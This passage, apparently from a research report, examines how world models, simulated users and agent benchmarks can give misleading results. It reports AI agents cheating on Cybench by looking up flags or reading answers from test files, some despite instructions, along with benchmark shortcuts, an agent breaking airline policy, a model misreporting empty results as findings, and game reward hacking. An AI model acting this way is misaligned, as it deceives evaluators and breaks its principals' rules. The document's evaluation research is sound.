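### Keeping the optimiser where the model is reliable

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose alternating between the model and the real environment. The trained agent plays the real game, the developer adds those runs to the data and retrains the model, and the agent trains in the model again. If the agent has found a trick that makes fireballs vanish in the model, the new recordings will show that they keep flying in the real game. Each round needs real experience, so researchers also try to limit how much the agent exploits the model's errors between rounds.

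*Short rollouts*, or short runs inside the model, are one way to limit compounding errors. Luo and colleagues report that researchers often keep rollouts below about 10 steps, because errors compound over a long run, as in the simulation lemma. Researchers can start each rollout from a recorded real state, so that the agent still practises the later parts of a task. The agent then needs a separate estimate of what happens after the rollout ends, and that estimate can also be wrong. Some models instead predict several steps at once, which avoids carrying errors from one prediction into the next, but several steps are harder to predict than one.

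An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. A policy that has to do well in all of them can't rely on a quirk of just one. But models with the same data and design can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate.

Developers can turn disagreement into a *penalty for uncertainty* by training the agent on a reduced reward:

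$$\tilde R(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty at each step is at least as large as the overestimate that the model's error could cause there, a policy's score in the model can't be higher than its real value. A good score is then a guarantee. If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the agent will just repeat what is in the recordings. And if the model is wrong but $u$ is small, the penalty does little.

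These defences are harder to apply to models that generate video. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) says that video generation takes so much computing that ensembles are impractical, and that existing video models can't indicate how uncertain their output is. Some newer ones predict the uncertainty of each small patch of the picture. Those estimates are reliable only for scenes like the training data, but an optimiser is most likely to find errors in other scenes.

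*HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to judge how unreliable each generated run is, and gives less weight to rewards from unreliable ones. This approach beat existing methods on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. The network learned from warning signs its designers had chosen, such as inconsistent depth, and the paper acknowledges that these may not cover every kind of error.

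### Training robots inside generated video

Many recent world models start as general video generators, which developers then train further on recordings of robots. Given a picture of the scene and the robot's next movements, the model generates the pictures that should follow. The policy takes these pictures as input and outputs its next movements. Developers don't have to build the scene by hand or measure physical properties such as the friction of a tea towel.

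Generated video can look right and still show something physically impossible. *Robotic Video World Models* describes objects that appear from nowhere and drinks poured into a cup without the level changing. In unfamiliar situations, the models tend to imitate the closest example from their training.

For training a policy, the most harmful error is a hallucinated success, in which the video shows the gripper picking up an object that it would have missed in reality. Reinforcement learning then rewards the actions that led to the miss. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this partly by starting some rollouts shortly before the gripper reaches the object, especially in situations where the current policy fails, so that the video model has less time to drift. They also trained the first version of the model on 1,500 runs and retrained it with another 1,000 from the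 improved policy.

They tested this on four groups of ten LIBERO tasks, with a policy that had started from a single demonstration per task. Every method could use 2,500 runs in the target environment for each group.

| Method | Average success | Success on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without a world model | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| Earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 13.8% |
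| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

The earlier method gained nothing on the longest tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. A policy trained on all the demonstrations already succeeded 88.1% of the time on average, and WoVR raised this to 96.0%. LIBERO is itself a simulator, so these figures measure the gap between two simulators. Jiang and colleagues also report gains on several real robots. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also improved the policy and the model in turn, and real-world success rates rose by 36.7% and 26.6% on two tasks after two rounds.

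### Testing robots inside generated video

Testing a policy in a world model needs less accuracy than training one there, because no optimiser is searching for the model's errors. Such testing could also save a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of one robot policy that took 100 hours of human labour for 2,500 runs.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo to a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. The model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The team also edited the opening images to add new backgrounds, toys or objects to pick up. For one policy, the model correctly ranked the changes by how much they would harm performance, and predicted and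 real success had a correlation of 0.86.

Edited pictures can also create situations that are too dangerous to stage. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the lid. The real robot did the same when the researchers set up both scenes with props. The method is limited because each run lasted only eight seconds, people had to judge the videos, and contact with small objects was often unrealistic.

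In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested what happens when a policy is unlike the training data, with the LIBERO simulator standing in for the real environment. A policy that had supplied part of the training data succeeded 91%, 72%, 56% and 47% of the time in LIBERO on four groups of tasks, while the world model predicted 69%, 56%, 28% and 16%. They then added random noise to the policy's actions.

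| Noise | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The model's estimates were too low for the familiar policy and far too high for the unfamiliar ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it preserves the relative ranking of policies, which is true among the noisy ones. But the original policy averages 66.5% over the four groups in reality and only about 42% in the model, below the 50% predicted for the policy with a little noise. That reversal could be chance, but the real gap between the two policies is more than 50 points, and the model failed to reproduce it. GPT-4o, which graded the attempts, rarely passed failed ones in real videos, so most of the overestimation probably came from the generated videos.

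Later models show the same weakness. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the predictions of earlier models followed the line

$$\text{predicted}=0.919\times\text{real}+0.087$$

A policy that really succeeds 90% of the time would be rated at 91%, but one that succeeds 10% of the time would be rated at 18%. The earlier models tended to show failed grasps succeeding. A likely reason is that many robot recordings are successful demonstrations, so the training data contains few failures. DreamTrue's own model removed most of this bias and cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a simulator.

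*PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on a robot's autonomous play and reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success. It ran each policy only 20 times on the real robot, so a real success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six general-purpose policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. In that test, the model received the opening picture and the sequence of actions the policy had taken. This is easier than letting the policy and model respond to each other, because flaws in the generated pictures couldn't change the policy's actions.

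A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that such agreement depends on which policies the researchers tested. A model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model.

Ma and colleagues compared seven video models and found that how useful a model was for testing robots depended mainly on whether it still followed the robot's actions faithfully late in a long run, and much less on short-term realism. They used 324,000 short generated segments joined into complete runs. People scored each run from 0 to 3, and a crude video with the right outcome scored higher than a convincing one with the wrong outcome.

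### Language models that play customers

Agents that work with people need an environment with people in it. Hiring people for every test is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. A language model can also simulate a tool or a whole program by writing what it would return for each command. This avoids building the software, but the simulated version may accept a request that the real one would reject, or confirm a booking and later have no record of it.

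τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, keeps the software real and simulates only the customer. It covers an airline and a shop. A test works like this:

1. A language model receives a written description of a customer, with a goal and any constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.
2. It writes to the agent as that customer.
3. The agent replies or uses tools that read and change a database, and it has to follow the company's rules.
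4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected result and gives a pass or a fail.

The simulated customer is thus part of the environment's transitions. If it volunteers information that a person would leave out, the task becomes easier, even though the database and the scoring haven't changed.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who played the same roles with the same agent on 165 tasks. They then compared the people's conversations with those of 31 language models. For each measured habit, such as politeness, they calculated

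$$\frac{2\min(m,h)}{m+h}\times 100$$

where $m$ is the model's rate and $h$ the human rate. If people were polite in 20% of messages and a model in 60%, the model would score 50. They averaged four groups of such scores with two others, one for the agent's success rate and one for the ratings customers gave it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The best model scored 76.0, and models specially trained to imitate users did no better than general ones.

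The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike. They gave all their details at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, while people were more likely to push back. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above what it achieves with people. Simulated customers also rated the service too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%.

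With tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's pass rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The difference was 17.2 points with GPT-5.1 and 8.1 points between two groups of people. So a simulated customer can give roughly the right pass rate without behaving much like a person. Later audits found faults in some of the tasks and their scoring, but the faults were the same for people and models. The people were also playing a part, and real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the models.

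*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. This is compatible with the "easy mode", because an average over many tasks can hide errors in opposite directions. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer relying on them would know least about how well the agent serves those customers.

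### Simulated patients and the Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten cases of everyday illness and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a web search. They collected 600 answers from each group.

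They also gave the full cases directly to the chatbots and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient. They instructed this model to use ordinary language, claim no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms.

| Who consulted the chatbot | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the chatbot read the full case) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
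| Real participants | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. They did worse at naming conditions, and the control group's odds of success on that task were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when given the full case. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Two people described symptoms of a dangerous brain bleed in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

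Simulated patients lost less information than people did, so their results were too good. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, they chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none, whereas people given the same case varied. A developer couldn't correct the simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount, because the simulations barely predicted which cases people would find difficult. The line relating results with people to simulated results would have had a slope of 1 if the two had risen point for point. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and slightly below zero for naming conditions.

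The trial took place in 2024, and today's chatbots are far more capable. They may ask better questions and offer fewer wrong suggestions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results with real users, and they recommend testing chatbots with people before release.

Errors in simulated people could do more harm in training than in testing. Zhou and colleagues warn that developers may end up optimising agents for the wrong behaviour. An agent trained with simulated customers who give every detail in their first message has no reason to learn to ask for missing details, yet it will pass a test that uses the same customers.

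## Benchmarks and the tasks they sample

A benchmark made of complete written cases, like those the Oxford researchers gave to chatbots, would measure a real ability, but not the one that matters to someone describing their own symptoms at home. Benchmarks for AI agents have the same problem, and they also have more parts than a written exam. A fault in any part can distort the score.

### From task to score

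SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming, consists of bugs that people reported in open-source Python projects and later fixed. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that human programmers checked. A score comes about in five steps:

1. The benchmark's makers choose the tasks. Here each task is a bug report and the project's code from before the fix.
2. Someone chooses an interface. A program called a scaffold sends the model its instructions, gives it tools such as a command line, and returns the result of each action.
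3. The evaluator limits the time, steps or money that the agent can use.
4. A grader marks the result. SWE-bench runs unit tests, small programs that check how the code behaves, which the agent does not get to see.
5. The evaluator turns the results into a percentage, which an index may combine with scores from other benchmarks.

The choice of tasks can determine which model comes first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they want to test AI in the fields where it will have most impact, and they criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx despite doing badly at software engineering. That ranking may be useful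 to an investor, but a town planning office would need a different set of tasks.

Even well-chosen tasks are only a sample. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 tasks and 10.4 points with 23. Adding tasks reduces this error, but it doesn't help if none of them resemble the tasks the benchmark is meant to represent.

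The interface can make a capable model fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples from agents' logs in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failures, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%.

Many agents do better the longer they work. On cybersecurity tasks, each tenfold increase in the text an agent processes improves its performance by roughly the same amount. A score obtained under a fixed limit on time or text therefore depends on both the model and the limit. It may understate what the model can do with a higher limit and still be the right figure for a company that would run the model under the same one.

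Grader errors have a less obvious effect. Suppose a model produces correct work on a share $s$ of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share $f_-$ of correct work and accepts a share $f_+$ of wrong work. The reported score is

$$s(1-f_-)+(1-s)f_+ = f_+ + s\,(1-f_--f_+)$$

If both error rates are 10%, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 58% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, so a 30-point difference between the models shrinks to 24. A perfect model would score only 90%.

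Combining benchmarks adds another complication, because some are much harder than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a method from educational testing. In the mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a_j=1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one that is a unit better is right 73% of the time. A computer finds the values that best fit the results, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests.

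An index that gives each model a single number can't show that a model is strong in one subject and weak in another. Lee gives an example from Epoch's overall index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Someone who used the overall index to choose a programming assistant would have picked Astra, the weaker of the two at software engineering.

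### Construct validity and "general" benchmarks

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and a very reliable test can still measure the wrong thing.

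In 2021 Raji, Bender and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. Their main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises. Researchers had come to treat progress on these as progress in vision or language understanding in general. Raji and colleagues argued that no finite collection can stand for a general ability, because somebody always picks the examples from particular places for particular reasons. They wanted benchmarks to be tied to specific, clearly stated tasks and used alongside other methods of evaluation.

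Tests of agents resemble real jobs more than a set of photographs does, but the criticism still applies. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects. Fixing them is a real part of software engineering, but it doesn't show whether a model can design a new system or maintain a bank's forty-year-old one.

Kirgis and colleagues separate two inferences people make when they base a decision on a score. The first is from the score to the model's ability at the tested tasks, and the second is from that ability to the model's usefulness at work. Faults inside the test can invalidate the first inference even if the tasks are perfectly chosen.

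### Passes that agents did not earn

Cybench is a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. People have published solutions to many of these challenges, so an agent with web access may be able to look up the answer. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, giving each agent web search and up to 30 minutes per challenge.

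They repeated the test with three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching online for the solution or reading the flag from the testing system's files. The third listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

A language model then read the record of every attempt, a program searched the same records for suspicious commands, and people settled the remaining disagreements. The program was needed because the language model tended to overlook cheating in records longer than 100 messages.

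When the models were given no instruction about cheating, their average pass rate was 41.5%. They cheated in 78 of the 210 passes, and without counting those passes the rate was 26.1%. Only one of the 22 models never cheated, and it passed no challenges. Earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in between 0.3% and 3.4% of the runs they examined, partly because they defined cheating more narrowly and some looked only at successful runs.

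For five of the models, the table shows how many of the 23 challenges each one passed and how many of those passes were clean, meaning the audit found no cheating.

| Model | All passes, no instruction | Clean, no instruction | Clean, told to be legitimate | Clean, threatened with failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
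| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |

Removing every pass that involved cheating underestimates a model's ability, because an agent that looks up an answer may also have been able to work it out. Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold because only two of its ten passes were clean, but it solved nine challenges cleanly once the instructions told it to. Across all the models, the clean pass rate was 36.0% with the milder instruction and 34.4% with the threat. Cheating therefore seems to have added about 6 or 7 points to what the models could do honestly, less than the 15 points estimated by removing the cheated passes.

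Eight models still passed challenges by cheating when the instructions threatened them with failure, though the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards looking for answers in the testing system. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on 30% of challenges with no instruction, 70% with the mild instruction and none with the threat. Cutting off the internet and keeping the answers out of the agent's reach would be safer than relying on a prompt, but it takes more engineering.

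Agents can also get an undeserved score without breaking any rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to discover an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best design, which uses 60 comparisons, was already public. An agent submitted that design, with no sign of having searched for one itself, and got full marks. The answer was correct, but the score isn't evidence that the agent can discover algorithms.

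They judge a score misleading only if the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. Reading a hidden file doesn't count if the file had no effect on the submission. Where they have a comparison run, they measure the inflation on a task as

$$G=S_{\text{exploit}}-S_{\text{intended}}$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. Their audit of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks found shortcuts in use in 67.0% of runs on one science benchmark and on 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, the benchmark with the sorting network. In the paired comparisons, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Those are differences on tasks where an agent had used a shortcut, so they don't tell us how much the average score on a whole benchmark is inflated.

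Models may also remember solutions from their training data, which is harder to see in a record. One check is to test a model on material too new for it to know well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games of Slay the Spire, a strategy game from almost ten years ago, at its basic difficulty. Models know a lot about that game, so Epoch also tested Astra on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't show that Astra is better at the new game, but Astra clearly doesn't depend only on having read about the old one.

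### Correct work marked wrong

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create in 2024. One reason was that some of the tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found this problem in at least 59% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the bug report, and others checked for features beyond those requested in the report. The other reason was contamination, since each of the leading models OpenAI tested could in some cases reproduce the original fix or details of the task from memory.

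Fifty-nine per cent of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who fixed all 500 bugs sensibly but failed the tests for those 82 would score about 84%, and the best models at the time scored about 81%. Better programming could therefore raise the score only slightly, but memory could still raise it further, because a model that remembers the original fix also remembers the names that the over-strict tests require.

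Tests outside programming have this fault too. A scoring bug in a set of tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, led it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, graders accepted too narrow a range of answers, which made Claude Opus 4.5 appear 17% worse than it was. Some benchmarks also count a refusal as a failure, although a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

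Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service test with a simulated customer. They used a strict measure called pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds on all five of five attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each attempt has a pass^5 of $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Faults in the tasks can lower this score sharply, because one misleading message from the simulated customer can spoil the whole set of five. They found that errors and ambiguities had caused the test to understate leading agents' pass^5 performance by nearly 50%.

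### Graders that disagree

A benchmark usually comes with correct answers, but a company whose agent serves real customers has none, so it often asks a language model to read each conversation and decide whether the agent did the job. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested whether the two kinds of grading agree, using 2,160 conversations from the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

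The benchmark's own grader checks the final database, as in τ-bench, while the language-model judge reads the conversation. The judge was very consistent, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same conversation twice. But it agreed with the benchmark's grader only 56.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if both verdicts were coin tosses. At least one of the two graders must therefore often have been measuring something other than success.

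In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's rules didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. Two people independently labelled 120 conversations and confirmed 11 cases where the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the company's policy.

A stronger judge passed 6 of the 11. When given the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

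Im also tried a simple rule with no language model. It compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change had happened, and it caught all 11. But the rule has a large advantage over the judge because the benchmark specifies whether there should have been a change, which a company with real customers doesn't know in advance. The rule also can't distinguish the right change from a wrong one, such as booking the wrong flight.

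Neither kind of grader is simply the correct one, because the final database may be right even though the agent broke a rule, for example by skipping a required confirmation. So it makes sense to grade the result and whether the agent followed the rules separately, as the human labellers did.

### Auditing the record of a run

An agent's log contains its instructions, its actions, what its tools returned and how the grader marked the result. Kirgis and colleagues argue that no evaluation of an agent is credible unless somebody examines the logs. Pass and fail marks don't show whether an agent that passed fixed the bug itself or found the fix in the project's later history, or whether an agent that failed made a typing error or deleted the whole project.

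Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, combined logs with other evidence. They took 84 passes that five agents had obtained on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and applied four checks to each:

- They ran the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output.
- They traced each value in the answer to see whether the agent had computed it, read it somewhere or just typed it in.
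- They compared the agent's closing report with what had happened.
- They ran the task five times to see whether the result stayed in the same band of pass, partial success or failure.

Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. The grader sometimes gave a zero to saved output it had earlier passed. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 42.2% of 180 passes met all four conditions.

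There is good evidence for each of the 19 passes, but the other 65 were not necessarily fake. A pass also fails the audit if the grader can't run again on the saved files. The stability test is demanding too. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five attempts, so the audit will often reject results from an agent that most users would consider dependable.

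Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which a score could shift by up to 6 points depending on which of the repeated runs the evaluator used. When a ranking is based on single runs, a lead of two or three points may therefore be luck.

Audits can miss problems too. A model that copies a published fix from memory may leave much the same log as one that worked the fix out, and an invented number looks computed when a script prints it. Auditors usually need language models to judge so many records, and those models make the kinds of mistake that Im found. Auditors also often have too little information. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because it hadn't been given enough information.

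### Whether the work is good enough to use

A fix can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Whitfill and colleagues at METR (2026) asked maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

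Maintainers are also inconsistent, and they rejected some human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. The estimate of one half already allows for this. However, the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally receive comments and try again. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025. So the study shows that the test results overstated how much usable work those agents produced, but not how today's agents would do after a round of comments.

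Epoch tested AI models on work its employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task with no human help, and the researchers marked the results against the standards they use for their colleagues.

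Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised all of the work if a colleague had submitted it. In one trial experiment, Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the empty results as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

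A model that meets 65% of the requirements hasn't necessarily done 65% of the work, because it may have met the easy ones first, and an employee still has to find and correct its mistakes. Hong and colleagues had to drop a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually meet the full standard in one attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated that job.

In the next round, a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that no model met the employee standard. The two models in the title were about level at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In October, the index had put GPT-6 Astra three points above Fable 5.1, but the two tied on the real tasks.

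The index therefore didn't predict which of two leading models would be more useful to Epoch. But a handful of tasks, with one attempt at each, can't measure the difference precisely. Epoch's tasks also represent only one kind of work, which involves a lot of research and writing. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx.

The Remote Labor Index offers a broader comparison, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared, and later Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The newer models also had better scaffolds,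 so not all of the rise is due to the models themselves. Freelance projects are hard partly because they require finished files in specialised formats, so an agent that produces nine tenths of an architect's drawings well still fails.

### Running out of measurable tasks

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its success rate. This works well if the model succeeds at most of the short tasks and fails at most of the long ones. If the model also succeeds at many of the longest tasks, METR can't tell from the data where the success rate falls to 50%.

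That happened early in 2026. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

METR therefore added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so tasks that are ten times too hard today will be about right in a year and too easy soon after. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because METR has to find skilled people who will spend days on each one.

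The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. A lot of research work has no such answers, and METR has begun to test models on that kind of work too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well. The rate is harder to determine because the experts who assess such work may disagree about what is good.

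### Ranking models and tracking progress

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this and reply that an inaccurate score can still be useful. If every score is too high by the same amount, better models still rank higher and a rising trend still means progress, just as a simulator that overrates every policy equally still ranks the policies correctly.

The errors are not equal, however. In the Cybench audit, Claude Opus 4.8 tied for second on total passes, with 19, but came eighth on clean passes. When the instructions asked for legitimate work, it solved 20 challenges cleanly, more than any other model, so removing the cheated passes had made its rank less accurate.

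The same results also support the defenders. Across the 21 models with usable data, total passes with no instruction correlate at 0.86 with clean passes under the milder instruction, while clean passes with no instruction correlate with them at only 0.72. One likely reason is that strong models often took shortcuts on challenges they could have solved without them. So on this benchmark the inflated scores ranked the models fairly well overall, even though they were poor estimates of how much each model could do. These figures all come from the same 23 challenges, so they don't show how well the ranking would hold for other hacking work.

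Large differences between models also tend to carry over to real tasks. Epoch found that the open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with its well-defined tasks, where the leading closed models did best. Differences of a few points near the top carry over less reliably, as the comparisons between Fable and Astra showed. A company choosing between two leading models would learn more by trying both on its own work than from their benchmark scores.

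Results on tests of real work have improved over time, as benchmark scores have. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold, and Epoch has handed a task over to a model. But the two kinds of evidence agree on little else. METR's horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three days, and models of the same generation fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

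It is uncertain whether progress is as fast outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI examined four measures in April 2026 and found that progress had sped up on three of them, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models directly on the result. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change.

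## Reward functions and what their designers value

If developers train a model to raise its score on a benchmark, the score becomes a reward function, and the model can learn to exploit the benchmark's errors.

Designers could avoid this by rewarding exactly what they want, but the real goal is often achieved too rarely to learn from or is too hard to state. Dharna and colleagues give the examples of a breakthrough at the end of a long research project, which is rare, and a suitably polite tone, which is hard to define.

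### Games with exploitable scores

The goal of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is to reach the bottom of the dungeon, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when a player has done this, but agents almost never do, so rewarding only that would teach them nothing. Researchers therefore commonly reward the game's own score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. They could keep gaining points this way because the early levels kept supplying monsters they could beat.

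In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI assumed in 2016 that an agent trained on the score would learn to race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players. If the targets had stayed down once hit, the same scoring rule would have led the boat along the course.

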